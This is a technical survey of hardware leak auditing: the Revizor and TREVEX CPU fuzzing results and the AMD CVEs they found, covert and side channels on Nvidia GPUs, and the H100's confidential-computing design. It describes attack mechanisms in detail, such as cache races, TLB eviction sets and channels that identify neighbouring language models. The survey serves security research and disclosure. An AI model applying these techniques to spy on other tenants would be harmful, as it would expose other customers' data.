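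Suppose the processor produces only two traces, A and B, and Revizor runs each input 40 times. If the first input gives A 30 times and the second gives it 28 times, the averages are 29 for A and 11 for B, and χ² is 1/29 + 1/11, or about 0.13. Noise could easily explain a difference this small. If the second input gives A only 10 times, both averages are 20, and χ² is 100/20 + 100/20 = 10, which suggests a real difference between the inputs.

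Running every input hundreds of times would have made the search far too slow, so Revizor starts with 15 runs per input. If it detects a violation, it repeats the test with 40, 160 and finally 320 runs, and reports the violation only if it appears every time. This method found known leaks about ten times faster than always using 320 runs, but it misses any leak too faint to show up in the first 15. With 50 inputs, each program needs at least 750 runs, or about 22 billion for 30 million programs. The campaign's total was of that order, so the great majority of programs were probably tested with only 15 runs per input.

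### What the campaign found

Oleksenko and colleagues tested three Intel processors (Kaby Lake, Coffee Lake and Raptor Cove) and three AMD processors (Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 4). They looked for leaks from a host to a virtual machine, between virtual machines, from the kernel to a program, and between programs. For each boundary, they tried more than 20 scenarios intended to provoke errors. For example, some scenarios removed write permission from a page of memory, and others let the attacker divide by zero or attempt instructions reserved for the kernel.

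The work comprised 304 separate campaigns of up to 100,000 programs each. In 88 machine-days, Revizor tested almost 30 million programs and made over 20 billion measurements. It produced only two false positives, both caused by unusually strong bursts of noise. The researchers counted four leaks as new, each of which has an identifier in the public CVE catalogue of security flaws:

| Leak | Where the tests found it | What an attacker can learn | AMD's response |
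|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-36357 | Zen 4 | Data that another virtual machine has used | Microcode and software updates |
| CVE-2024-36350 | Zen 4 | Data that the kernel has recently written | Microcode and software updates |
| CVE-2024-36349 | Zen 1 and all three Intel chips | A register that usually holds a processor ID | No fix planned |
| CVE-2024-36348 | Zen 2 and Zen 4 | 16 bits of processor settings | No fix planned |

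Revizor also found all six types of known leak that the set-up could provoke, which is good evidence that the tool works. It also detected known flaws in protections. On some AMD processors, a division by zero can transiently return data from an earlier division. The first Linux fix performed a harmless division in the code that handles the error. Revizor showed that this was ineffective, as security experts had already realised. The final fix, which performs the division before every return to a program, passed the test.

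The Meltdown results show why retesting after each repair is useful. Marking the kernel's pages as absent didn't stop the attack. Removing their entries from the page table did, but Revizor then found an MDS leak in the same place. It found no violation once the researchers also used VERW, an instruction that clears internal buffers on updated processors.

### The two serious AMD leaks

In CVE-2024-36357, the attacker's virtual machine reads from a virtual address that the victim's machine also uses for data. The address maps to different physical memory in each machine, but the victim's data is still in the cache and affects the timing of the attacker's next operations. The code that Revizor found uses this timing difference to create a race between an error and a later memory read. One bit of the victim's data determines whether the read happens before the processor handles the error, and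 the attacker can see the outcome in the cache. By changing which bit decides the race, the attacker could read any memory that the victim has used, one bit at a time.

CVE-2024-36350 relies on a similar race and lets an ordinary program learn the data from roughly the kernel's last 32 writes to memory. The attacker can select one of these writes by adding further writes.

When Oleksenko and colleagues wrote their paper, they didn't know what caused the leak between virtual machines, and they warned that simpler code might also trigger it. AMD's *Technical Guidance for Mitigating Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025) explained the cause. The processor sometimes predicts that a read will finish quickly and starts the operations that depend on it, but the data isn't there. AMD calls this a false completion. The processor repeats the read later, but by then the dependent operations have received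 invalid data.

In the leak between virtual machines, the invalid data comes from the innermost cache. The processor uses a small table, indexed by virtual address, to predict where in this cache the data will be, and the table can point to an entry that holds another virtual machine's data. In the leak from the kernel, a read matches an earlier write whose data isn't ready yet, and it receives the previous contents of that write's slot in the queue of pending writes.

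According to AMD, instructions that receive the invalid data as an address don't load anything, so the standard Spectre technique of using a secret as a position in an array reveals nothing. The data can be inferred only from the timing of other instructions. This may help explain why nobody had found the leaks by varying known attacks.

The campaign had found the cache leak between virtual machines, and AMD concluded that it could also carry data from the kernel to a program, from a host to a virtual machine and between programs. The researchers had tested one chip from the affected family, but AMD's list of affected processors has 16 entries, including the Milan and Genoa server chips. AMD also believes that a malicious cloud operator could have used the flaw to infer data from a confidential virtual machine. Customers can check the attestation report to confirm that the operator has installed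 the new microcode.

The practical severity of the leaks is less clear. Oleksenko and colleagues consider the potential impact of the cache leak high because it exposes arbitrary memory of another customer. AMD emphasises that the necessary conditions are short-lived, so an attacker must typically make the victim run many times. The Hacker News' *AMD Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025) lists a severity score of 5.6 out of 10 for each leak. Neither the researchers nor AMD gives a leakage rate in bits per second.

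### Results that AMD had ruled out or could not reproduce

In 2019, AMD stated in a white paper that its processors were not vulnerable to rogue system register reads, in which a program transiently reads a register without permission. The two minor leaks contradict this. AMD doesn't plan to fix them because the registers contain nothing sensitive, and Intel had earlier made the same decision in a similar case. Leaking the settings does bypass a protection, though, because AMD's processors have a feature that is supposed to stop programs from running the instruction involved. An auditor who trusted the white paper would have had no reason to run these tests.

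On the Zen 1 processor, Revizor also reported violations in two scenarios involving page-table errors. AMD tested a processor with an equivalent design, microcode, BIOS and operating system and could not reproduce them. Oleksenko and colleagues decided that further investigation wasn't feasible, and they count the result as neither a new leak nor a false positive. The two processors may have differed in some way that neither side noticed, or something in the researchers' set-up may have caused the violations. Access to the chip's design would make it easier to tell.

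### From private report to publication

The researchers reported their findings to the vendors in June 2024, and AMD issued its security bulletin on July 8, 2025. According to Oleksenko and colleagues' publication page, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper for its 2025 meeting, but an embargo delayed publication until the May 2026 meeting, where the paper won a Distinguished Paper Award.

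An embargo gives the vendor time to prepare a fix before attackers learn of the flaw. Here the fix required new microcode and changes to operating systems and hypervisors, the programs that manage virtual machines. Computer makers then had to distribute the microcode in their own updates. But for about 13 months, customers had no public account of the leaks, and independent researchers could not look for related ones. The researchers who found the leaks knew how to trigger them, but only AMD could say why they happened and which other products had them.

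The vendor also strongly influences how the public first hears of a flaw. *Security Center*, the server maker MiTAC Computing's list of security updates, includes a description in which AMD "discovered" the attacks while investigating the Microsoft report. AMD did identify the underlying mechanism, but it was investigating leaks that Revizor had already found.

### TREVEX: testing without a contract

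Both the contract and the emulator limit what Revizor can test. The researchers had to leave out several instructions because the emulator handled them incorrectly. *TREVEX* (2026), by Daniel Weber, Fabian Thomas and colleagues at CISPA, a German research centre, presents a tool that needs neither a contract nor an emulator. It relies on the fact that most operations have only one correct result. If a processor transiently works with any other value, that value must have come from somewhere it shouldn't.

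Suppose a division should give 7. The test uses the result as an array index, so each value the processor uses as the result loads a different entry into the cache. If only entry 7 is cached, the test has found no leak. If entry 42 is cached too, the processor must have briefly used 42 as the result.

To test whether such values can come from another program, TREVEX runs a victim at the same time on the same processor core. According to *TREVEX and VVI* (2026), an outside analysis, the victim executes the same instruction as the attacker, or one of the same category. This fills whatever hidden buffers the instruction uses with the victim's data, so the auditor doesn't have to know which buffers they are.

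Weber and colleagues tested 20 processor designs from Intel, AMD and Zhaoxin, a Chinese manufacturer. According to *TREVEX and VVI*, testing each chip took 25 hours. TREVEX tried 14,000 instructions in 100 test cases each and ran each test case 100 times, for a total of 140 million executions per chip.

The main discovery was Floating Point Divider State Sampling (FP-DSS), a leak in the unit that AMD's older Zen and Zen+ processors use to divide numbers with decimal places. Weber and colleagues showed that an ordinary program, or even a malicious website, could use it to obtain data from the operating system. AMD (2026) rated the severity as low, at 2.0 out of 10, because little privileged code uses such numbers and only limited kinds of data leak. Operating systems can prevent the leak by changing one processor setting.

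The campaign included a Zen 1 processor and a scenario for leaks from division, but Revizor could not have found FP-DSS because the pool of instructions contained only integer arithmetic.

TREVEX also found a new way to trigger floating-point value injection (FPVI), an attack known since 2021 in which a program transiently calculates with a wrong number. The new trigger works on AMD processors of every generation from Zen to Zen 5. When a program multiplies two numbers of about 10⁻²⁶⁹, the product is too small to represent, so the correct result is zero. While microcode computes that result, the processor passes a different value to the instructions that follow. Researchers had previously described FPVI as a problem with inputs that are themselves too small for the normal number format.

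AMD (2026) treats this as part of the existing flaw because the published descriptions don't strictly require such inputs, and says its earlier advice remains valid. *TREVEX and VVI* agrees that the main recommendation, a setting that rounds extremely small numbers to zero, stops the leak. It warns that some software may instead check only for very small inputs, which would miss the new trigger. The risk is mainly to web browsers, which run code from strangers and must follow standards that forbid the rounding. AI inference software usually rounds such numbers already, for speed.

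Zhaoxin's processors were also vulnerable to FPVI. For Intel, the analysis lists three findings under the name "Zero-at-ret" but doesn't explain what an attacker could do with them.

TREVEX can also miss leaks, because it tests for wrong values that affect which data the processor loads. Based on AMD's explanation, this test seems poorly suited to detecting the two serious leaks that Revizor found, in which the invalid data affects only timing. However, Weber and colleagues report that TREVEX reliably detects known vulnerabilities on affected processors.

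### What a clean result means

Suppose Revizor runs 100,000 random programs and reports no violations. If a fraction q of the programs the template can produce would expose a leak, the chance of missing it every time is (1 − q)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when q is about 0.00003. The auditor can be fairly confident that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 such programs expose a leak, provided that Revizor detects every violation it triggers. But an attacker needs only one working program and can write it by hand.

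Revizor misses some violations. When Oleksenko and colleagues repeated the successful experiments ten times with different random programs, the tool found 85% of the violations within an hour but never found 4%. The real rate of missed leaks is probably higher, because the repetitions included only leaks that Revizor had already found once. Each campaign also stopped at the first violation, so a known leak that the researchers couldn't fix may have hidden another in the same scenario.

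The contract matters as much as the number of tests, because a leak that the contract allows does not count as a violation. The campaign's contract allowed memory addresses to leak, so a clean result does not show that a program is safe if its addresses depend on a secret, as they do in the AES implementations that Tromer and colleagues attacked. If the contract allowed no leaks, Revizor would report these too, but also a great deal of harmless and well-known behaviour.

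The tests did not cover some kinds of leak. Revizor does not yet support memory shared between two parties or self-modifying code. The campaign looked for data leaving the victim, not for attacks that feed false data into it, although the researchers say the tool could be adapted to find those. It also left out attacks in which one party trains the predictors that another relies on.

In August 2026, researchers at MIT published another attack of that last kind, called interrupt injection. According to CybersecAsia's *Researchers discover way to bypass CPU Spectre v2 protections* (2026), it exposed the contents of a Linux password file on AMD and Intel processors despite existing protections. Revizor's campaign would probably have missed it, if only because the tool turns off interrupts to reduce noise. The disclosure also gave administrators less information to act on than AMD's 2025 bulletin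 had. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack has no CVE identifier, that Intel sees no need for a fix, and that AMD's bulletin on the attack doesn't identify the Linux change that contains a fix.

An auditor can measure a detector's blind spots by testing it on planted flaws. Crucible, a tool presented at the same 2026 conference as Revizor's campaign and TREVEX, simulates known processor vulnerabilities on hardware that doesn't have them. Its developers reproduced three complete attacks, including one that uses Meltdown to steal a key from the disk-encryption program VeraCrypt. Existing random-testing tools found the simulated flaws about as well as they find the real ones. The developers also added two invented vulnerabilities, which can show whether a tool finds only the kinds of flaw its makers anticipated.

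A detected leak also needs careful measurement before anyone can say how dangerous it is. *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* (Fayolle, De Almeida Braga, Geimer and Maurice, 2026) reviewed 83 papers on microarchitectural side channels from leading conferences, checking for 19 common flaws in how researchers evaluate attacks, such as testing only on highly simplified systems or not explaining how they calculated the error rate. The papers had an average of 5.72 flaws each. Some papers count only flipped bits as errors, while others also count missing or extra bits, so two channels with "5% errors" may not be comparable.

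Fayolle and colleagues left out papers that deal only with transient execution, so their average doesn't cover Revizor or TREVEX. However, Revizor also takes its measurements in a highly controlled environment. This is sensible for finding leaks, but speeds measured in such conditions wouldn't carry over to a busy cloud server.

### What access to the design adds

An auditor who has the chip's design can simulate the chip and watch data move through it, instead of inferring that movement from the cache. *Phantom Trails* (2025) describes a tool that does this for BOOM, an open-source processor. Within 24 hours, and without templates based on known attacks, the tool reliably found every Spectre and Meltdown variant known to affect BOOM. It also found a new variant, in which an attacker makes the processor mispredict a branch by training a nearby instruction, and BOOM's maintainers acknowledged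 the problem. According to *Phantom Trails*, earlier tools of this type looked for programs that leak a particular secret, sometimes all the way to a measurable side channel, and such programs are too rare for a random search to work well.

*Fuzzilicon* (Lenzen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests finished x86 processors with a tool that can observe the microcode as it runs, which gives a partial view of the processor's internals without the design files.

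An auditor with the full design can also try to prove that a processor satisfies a contract for all programs. Reineke describes successful proofs for Ibex and other small open-source processors, but current methods don't scale to anything as complex as a commercial chip. Outside researchers couldn't apply these methods to AMD's or Intel's processors anyway, because the designs are closed. Reineke thinks the complexity probably prevents the manufacturers from using them too.

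## Timing measurements on shared Nvidia GPUs

Revizor can compare an AMD or Intel chip with an emulator because both companies publish their instruction sets. Nvidia documents only PTX, an intermediate language that works across several generations of its GPUs. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine et al., 2026) explains that the native instructions the chips execute are proprietary. Auditors of these GPUs therefore rely heavily on timing measurements.

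A large GPU contains many small processors called streaming multiprocessors (the H100 has 132). Each has its own first-level cache, and they all share a second-level cache and the graphics memory. By default, programs take turns using the whole GPU. An optional feature called Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs run at the same time, and many of the experiments described here depend on it.

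### Finding the size and shape of a cache

Auditors measure a GPU's caches by pointer chasing. Each element of an array holds the position of the next element to read, so the GPU can't start a read until it has finished the previous one, and the program can time each read separately. The auditor repeats this with larger and larger arrays. The average read time stays flat while the array fits in a cache and rises once the array outgrows it, because some reads then go to a slower level of memory.

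Naghibijouybari, Khasawneh and Abu-Ghazaleh (2017), in *Constructing and Characterizing Covert Channels on GPGPUs*, measured a small cache for constants on a Tesla K40C by timing reads from arrays of increasing size. Reads began to slow down when the array passed 2,048 bytes, which gave the size of the cache. The time then rose in eight steps, each 64 bytes wide, as one cache set after another overflowed. This showed that the cache has eight sets and 64-byte blocks, so each set holds 2,048 / (64 × 8) = 4 blocks.

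Newer GPUs change their clock speed with the workload, which can make timing measurements misleading. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2024) report in *Invalidate+Compare* that an RTX 3080's clock speed ranges from 210 to 2,100 megahertz. At top speed, a read that finds its data in the shared cache takes about 530 clock cycles. A read from memory takes about the same number at around 550 megahertz, so a fixed threshold can't separate cache reads from memory reads.

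In one experiment, researchers checked data values instead of measuring times. Nvidia's multiprocessors don't keep their private caches consistent with one another. Two multiprocessors loaded the value 0 from memory, then the first overwrote it with 1 and the second with 2. The first then ran the "discard" instruction, which Nvidia documents as removing data from the shared cache. When both read the value again, the first got 0 and the second still got 2. The instruction had therefore also cleared the first multiprocessor's private cache, which the documentation doesn't mention.

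### The first GPU covert channels

Naghibijouybari and colleagues used the constant cache to build one of the first covert channels on a GPU. The sender and receiver had to run on the same multiprocessor. Nvidia doesn't publish how its GPUs place programs, so the researchers launched pairs of programs in different configurations and recorded where each block of threads ran. The GPU distributed the first program's blocks across the multiprocessors in turn, then gave the second program the remaining capacity. The K40C has 15 multiprocessors, so if each program launched 15 blocks, both programs ran on every multiprocessor.

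The two programs used Prime+Probe on a single cache set. The receiver's reads took about 112 clock cycles for a 1 and 49 for a 0. Restarting both programs for every bit limited the channel to about 40 kilobits a second. Keeping them running and using two more cache sets to signal "ready to send" and "ready to receive" raised this to 75 kilobits. Sending six bits at once through six sets gave 285 kilobits, and using all 15 multiprocessors gave over 4 megabits a second without errors.

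They found other channels in the GPU's arithmetic units. On the K40C, a sine calculation took 18 cycles when the receiver had the units to itself and 24 when the sender used them too. The sender and receiver ran as parallel streams, a feature that lets one process run several compute kernels. The tests therefore showed that the hardware can carry a signal, but not that two separate customers could use it.

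### An unreported translation cache

A GPU's memory unit, like that of Intel's Haswell, keeps recent address translations in translation lookaside buffers (TLBs). In *(Mis)managed*, Nayak, B. and colleagues (2021) mapped the TLBs of the GTX 1080 Ti, for which Nvidia provides no public TLB counters. Pointer chasing showed that read time rose at array sizes of 1, 65 and 1,025 megabytes, so there had to be three TLB levels. To rule out data-cache effects, the researchers turned off the innermost data cache and kept the data they read small enough to stay in the next one.

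Nobody had publicly reported the third level on this generation of chips. With ordinary GPU memory allocation, a program would need more than 32 gigabytes to fill it, and the card has 11. Nayak and colleagues used unified virtual memory, which gives the CPU and GPU a common address space and divides memory into smaller pages, so just over one gigabyte was enough.

They then worked out how much memory each TLB entry covers by changing the distance between reads. Suppose a TLB has 16 entries that cover 64 kilobytes each. Reads 32 or 64 kilobytes apart will overflow it once the array exceeds 1 megabyte. Reads 128 kilobytes apart skip every second block of 64 kilobytes, so the array must exceed 2 megabytes before the program needs a 17th entry. The first level behaved in exactly this way. The same method, with larger distances, gave the sizes of the other two:

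| Level | Entries | Memory per entry | Sets | Shared by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16 | 64 kilobytes | 1 | Nobody; each multiprocessor has its own |
| Second | 64, plus 1 spare | 1 megabyte | 8 | A group of multiprocessors |
| Third | 1,024, plus 1 spare | 1 megabyte | 128 | The whole GPU |

The researchers discovered the spare entries through an odd result at the second level. They were looking for eviction sets, which are groups of addresses that compete for the same set. If reading a new address slows the next read of an earlier one, the two addresses belong to the same group. They found six groups of eight addresses and one group of 17. Hardware designers are unlikely to build seven sets of unequal size, so the researchers suspected that there were eight sets of eight, plus a single entry that holds the most recently evicted translation. Two full sets and the spare entry would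 account for the group of 17.

To test this, they repeated the search from different starting addresses and merged groups that shared addresses, which left eight. They then filled all eight sets exactly and read one more address. That read was still fast, as the theory predicted, and reads slowed down when they added more addresses.

The eviction sets also revealed how the GPU assigns addresses to sets. In the third level, the seven bits of the set number are

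o₀ = a₂₀ ⊕ a₂₇ ⊕ a₃₄, o₁ = a₂₁ ⊕ a₂₈ ⊕ a₃₅, and so on up to o₆ = a₂₆ ⊕ a₃₃ ⊕ a₄₀,

where aₙ is bit n of the address. In a simple arrangement with 128 sets, the addresses at 0 and 128 megabytes would fall into the same set. Here they don't, because the address at 128 megabytes has a₂₇ = 1 and goes into set 1. The address at 129 megabytes has both a₂₀ and a₂₇ equal to 1, which cancel out, so it competes with address 0. A sender and receiver who didn't know the formula would often miss each other.

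Nvidia lists no page size of 1 megabyte, so either one entry covered 16 neighbouring 64-kilobyte pages, or each miss made the GPU load 16 separate translations in advance. Nayak and colleagues read 65 addresses spaced 1 megabyte apart, then another 65 halfway between them. If each page had needed its own entry, the 130 pages would not have fit in 65 entries and some reads would have missed. None did, so the GPU was combining neighbouring pages into one entry.

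To find out which TLB levels were shared, the researchers filled a TLB with one program, ran a second program that used different addresses, and then ran the first again. The first program's reads all missed in the third level, wherever on the GPU the two programs had run. This made the third level suitable for a covert channel using Prime+Probe. The channel was slow and unreliable when the sender and receiver took turns on the GPU. With MPS, which let them run at the same time, it was 40 times faster and carried 81 kilobits a second. The researchers used it to leak rows from a database through a modified software library.

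### Delays in graphics memory and between GPUs

Two studies from 2025 found channels outside the GPU's caches. One of them, *Not so Refreshing* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), exploited refresh management, a protection against Rowhammer attacks, in which reading one row of memory many times flips bits in neighbouring rows. Refresh management counts how often programs open rows in each part of a memory bank. When the count reaches a threshold, the memory refreshes the rows at risk. If the count reaches a higher limit, that part of the bank stops responding until a refresh has lowered the count, so any other program with data there has to wait too.

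To send a 1, the sender opens four rows in rotation until the delays begin. To send a 0, it does nothing. The receiver times its reads from another row in the same part of the bank. The two programs don't have access to physical addresses, but they can coordinate on a location because the GPU allocates memory in order. The receiver allocates all the free memory in 2-megabyte pieces and then frees all but the last, and the sender takes the piece before it. The delay is detectable for only about three microseconds, so both programs must run at the same time, which requires MPS.

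*NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) studied NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed connection between GPUs. The receiver repeatedly copies 256 bytes from one GPU to another and times each copy. The sender sends a 1 by copying data over the same link, which slows the receiver down. Even a 4-byte transfer caused a delay of more than 10%.

| Shared resource | GPU | Kilobytes per second | Error rate |
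|---|---|---|---|
| One memory bank | RTX 3080 | 50.8 | 0.03% |
| One memory bank | RTX 4060, SK Hynix memory | 55.0 | 0.68% |
| One memory bank | RTX 4060, Samsung memory | 52.7 | 0.75% |
| One memory bank | RTX 3070 Ti | 44.1 | 0.98% |
| NVLink | Tesla V100 | 8.8 | 4.78% |
| NVLink | Tesla P100 | 7.6 | 1.86% |

At 50 kilobytes a second, one gigabyte takes 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours, to pass through a single memory bank. A 256-bit encryption key takes less than a millisecond. Nazaraliyev and colleagues doubled the speed on the RTX 4060 to 110 kilobytes a second by using two pairs of addresses at once, but the error rate rose to 5%. Correcting that many errors would reduce the speed by more than a quarter, so a gigabyte would still take about 3.5 hours.

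The V100 NVLink channel has a higher raw speed than the P100 channel, but after accounting for errors, the capacity formula gives it a lower reliable rate, about 51 kilobits a second compared with about 53. This comparison is rough because the measured error rates also count missing and extra bits.

The NVLink timing channel worked between programs in the same virtual machine. Zhang, Marquez and colleagues also found a leak between separate virtual machines on Google's cloud. Each machine had its own GPU, but an unused NVLink still connected the two GPUs. An attacker who installed an older driver in their own machine could read the link's traffic counters and identify which 3D character the other machine was drawing. The attack's F1 score, which combines how often its guesses were right with what share of the true cases it caught, was over 88%.

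### Learning from the length of a turn

Programs that never run at the same moment can still reveal information through how they take turns. Nvidia has not fully documented how long each turn lasts, so Kim, Lim and colleagues measured it in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (2026) using a compute kernel that only runs an empty loop. They gradually lengthened the loop and timed it at each length, once alone and once with another program sharing the GPU.

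On an RTX 3080, a loop took nearly the same time with or without another program running, until it lasted 2.1 milliseconds. Longer loops took more time when another program was running, because the GPU interrupted them to give the other program a turn. The maximum turn was therefore about 2 milliseconds, and it was the same on an RTX 2080 Ti and an RTX 4090.

The spy can then run a loop that needs 2.5 milliseconds of GPU time, which takes two turns with exactly one of the victim's turns in between. If the loop finishes after 3.2 milliseconds, and switching adds about 0.2, the victim's turn lasted about 3.2 − 2.5 − 0.2 = 0.5 milliseconds. Repeating this measurement records the victim's turns over time.

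Kim and colleagues used such records to tell which of 20 neural networks a victim was training, with an average F1 score of 94.4%. In 92.1% of cases, they also identified which of 200 websites a victim was visiting. MPS did not prevent them from identifying websites, because it combines only programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's computing platform, and browsers use graphics software. They reported no bandwidth because their study did not involve a sender.

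Other activity on the GPU made the attack much less reliable. With one to three background programs running, the average F1 score for neural networks was 85.9% if the attacker had trained its classifier with the same number of programs. If the number was different, the score fell as low as 50.2%.

### Testing Nvidia's hardware partitions

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which Nvidia introduced in 2020, divides one GPU into up to seven instances. Each has its own multiprocessors, sections of the second-level cache, memory controllers and memory channels. Nvidia states that workloads in different instances don't interfere with each other in this cache and that the design mitigates cache attacks. An outside auditor can test this claim by running programs in two instances and checking whether one affects the other.

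MIG instances still share some resources. Miao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Veiled Pathways* (2024), found that instances compete for the PCIe link between the GPU and the rest of the computer, and built a covert channel across it. Nvidia never promised to isolate this link. Gu and colleagues add that a victim running an AI model that fits entirely in GPU memory hardly uses the link, so there is little to observe. They also cite a 2023 study which found that the first version of MIG did not partition the TLB. Nvidia says it has fixed this in the Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

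Gu and colleagues examined the partitioned cache on an H100. The partition prevented ordinary reads and writes in one instance from pushing out another instance's data. The only exception they found to this isolation was that closing a program on the GPU emptied the cache of every instance, but programs close too rarely for this to be of much use to an attacker.

The researchers also used Nvidia's profiler, which reads the GPU's event counters, to look for other kinds of interference. In one GPU instance, they ran a simple counting loop that barely uses memory. The profiler attributed about 2,000 cache requests to the loop when the neighbouring instance was idle, and about 43,000 when a program there was launching compute kernels. Almost all the extra requests were memory barriers, which make the GPU finish earlier memory operations before it starts later ones. They believe that a barrier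 in one instance triggers operations in the cache sections of all the others.

An attacker usually can't use the profiler, so the researchers looked for an effect on timing. Ordinary reads were 0.6% slower on average while the neighbour launched kernels, but individual measurements overlapped too much to be useful. They noticed a special read instruction, LD.STRONG.GPU, in the machine code of Nvidia's libraries, but could find no official description of it. Its reads slowed down by only 0.7%, but so consistently that the receiver could detect the neighbour's activity.

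The resulting covert channel had a peak capacity of 1.57 kilobits a second. At that speed, sending a gigabyte would take about 59 days, but sending a 256-bit key would take less than 0.2 seconds.

The same effect also works as a side channel, because AI models launch kernels constantly. GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small language model, launched about 19,000 in one run. A program in another instance could time its own reads to tell which of 20 language models the victim was running, with an F1 score of 94.3%. It could also determine the exact length of GPT-Neo's answers between 30 and 100 tokens (words or parts of words) with 97.4% accuracy. This requires the victim to process one request at a time. Gu and colleagues think this is common with MIG, since services with many users tend to need whole GPUs.

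An H200, also from the Hopper generation, gave consistent results. On the older A30 and A100, barriers also crossed between instances, but launching a kernel did not trigger them. The covert channel still worked on those GPUs, but the attacks on language models did not, so in this respect the second version of MIG leaks more than the first. Nvidia gave the researchers no details of any fix for Hopper. It said the stronger isolation in its newer Blackwell GPUs makes the signal harder to separate from noise. Gu and colleagues did not test a Blackwell GPU, and they could not test MIG together with confidential computing because Nvidia had not yet released the driver for that combination.

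### Using the same signals for defence

A program's owner can also use side-channel signals to check that the program is running correctly. ShadowScope, a research system, records the signals that a compute kernel produces in a trusted run and compares later runs with this reference. A mismatch may mean a memory error or an attack has changed what the kernel does. Other programs and changes in scheduling can easily distort a single long recording, so ShadowScope builds its reference from short, reusable pieces.

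A hardware-assisted version of ShadowScope performs some of the checks inside the GPU and slows programs by 4.6% on average. Customers can't add such hardware to a finished chip, so the manufacturer would have to build it in. ShadowScope also can't detect a leak that was present in the trusted run, because the leak would be part of the reference.

### Limits of timing tests

Most of these results apply only to particular generations of hardware. NVBleed covers the first two versions of NVLink but not the third, which the A100 uses. Nazaraliyev and colleagues tested consumer graphics cards and a small embedded system. Many data-centre GPUs use a different type of memory. One standard for that memory includes refresh management, but manufacturers can set different thresholds. Software versions can matter too, but Gu and colleagues got the same results with drivers released between August 2024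 and July 2025.

The attacker also has to share hardware with the victim. Most of the studies assume that the attacker already does, which may be difficult to arrange on a commercial cloud. Renting a whole GPU removes most of the channels described here, but not necessarily those in the links between GPUs.

Timing tests can't show that an auditor has found every shared resource, and some channels don't involve a delay. On an RTX 3080 with MPS, Miao and colleagues sent messages by changing how long the graphics memory ran at high speed. The receiver read the memory's current speed from Nvidia's monitoring software, which required no special privileges.

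Using one of Nvidia's own software tools, Gu and colleagues found two undocumented types of memory barrier, one of which also affected other instances. Their earlier tests of ordinary reads, writes and atomic operations had shown no visible effect on the neighbouring instance. From those tests alone, they would have concluded that the partition worked as Nvidia described.

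## Nvidia's confidential-computing firmware examined from outside

Customers who rent a whole GPU avoid most of the timing channels between users, but the company that runs the machine can normally still read their data. Its administrators can copy a virtual machine's memory, read the GPU's memory and record all traffic between the two. GPU confidential computing, which Nvidia introduced with the H100, is meant to prevent this. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists prompts, training data and model weights among the protected data.

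Customers have to take much of this on trust, because most of the firmware and software involved is closed. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University examined the system from outside. They found that Nvidia encrypts most of the data and commands that the host could intercept, but leaves some information about them readable. They could not establish how Nvidia protects the path that carries the AI model.

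### What the H100 promises

The GPU can't keep data from the host on its own, so the customer runs Nvidia's driver inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts. The GPU sets aside most of its own memory as a protected region that the host can't read. Nvidia developed this region from an older feature that stops people from copying films while a GPU decodes them.

Data inside the protected region is in plain text. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 doesn't encrypt its memory, so the protection depends on blocking access to it and on the difficulty of tapping memory inside the chip's package. H100s also don't encrypt the data they send each other over NVLink.

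Everything sent between the CPU and the GPU crosses the PCIe link, which the host can observe. The CPU also stops the GPU from reading the confidential machine's private memory. The driver therefore encrypts data and puts it in a staging buffer in ordinary memory that both sides can reach. The GPU copies the data and decrypts it. Results return the same way. The host can read and alter the staging buffers, but it should find only encrypted data there.

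Nvidia's design assumes an attacker who controls the host's operating system, hypervisor and firmware, and who can record or change traffic on the PCIe link. It isn't intended to stop such an attacker from shutting down the service or opening the GPU's package to probe the circuits.

### The closed controllers

Four kinds of component inside the GPU do most of the security work. The FSP, GSP and SEC2 are small processors that run Nvidia's firmware, and the copy engines are hardware units that move data:

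| Component | Main tasks | Session keys |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Starts first and checks the firmware that starts the GSP | None |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Manages the GPU and agrees on encryption keys with the driver | 6 |
| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Checks and decrypts commands, wipes memory | 6 |
| Copy engines | Move data into and out of protected memory, decrypting or encrypting it on the way | 32 |

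Secure boot is a chain of signature checks that should prevent anyone from running altered firmware. *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes how it begins. The FSP starts from read-only memory as soon as the GPU has power. The driver then sends it the location of a small firmware image, along with the image's hash (a short fingerprint of the file), a public key and a signature. If the signature is valid, the FSP starts the image, which checks and starts the GSP's main firmware. The FSP must also be able to recognise the public key as Nvidia's, because otherwise anyone could supply their own key with a matching signature. The documentation doesn't explain how the FSP does this.

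The later steps are less clear. An Nvidia engineer wrote on the company's forum that the GSP starts SEC2, but this happens inside the GPU, where the researchers couldn't observe it. Nvidia's descriptions also conflict. In a 2023 talk, Nvidia's speakers said the FSP turns on confidential mode and handles attestation, but in the company's patents, SEC2 does both. Gu, Valdez and colleagues point out that the discrepancy doesn't affect security, since customers have to trust both components. But an auditor who obtained the firmware would need to know which component's code to examine.

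During start-up, the driver and the GSP agree on a master secret, from which they derive 44 session keys. Of these, 32 belong to the eight copy engines that handle protected transfers, because each engine has a separate key for each combination of two transfer directions and two software privilege levels. Each channel also keeps its own message counter, so the GPU rejects an old message that an attacker resends.

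The list of keys also points to a weakness. SEC2 can decrypt but can't encrypt, and all six of its keys protect data sent to it. No key protects the signals that SEC2 sends back to the driver.

### How the researchers looked inside

Nvidia disables event counters in confidential mode, so the researchers couldn't use them. However, Nvidia publishes the source code of its main driver and of the driver that manages unified memory, and the researchers modified both to record commands, transfers and the use of keys. Nvidia's CUDA software is closed, but it calls OpenSSL, which is open source, so they loaded a modified copy of OpenSSL that recorded these calls. They dumped the shared buffers from the host to find out what a malicious operator could read. They then compared their observations with Nvidia's patents.

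| Evidence | What it could show | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Modified open drivers | Which commands the drivers send, which keys they use, how long transfers take | What the GPU's firmware does with a command |
| Modified OpenSSL library | Which keys CUDA uses | How CUDA launches a compute kernel |
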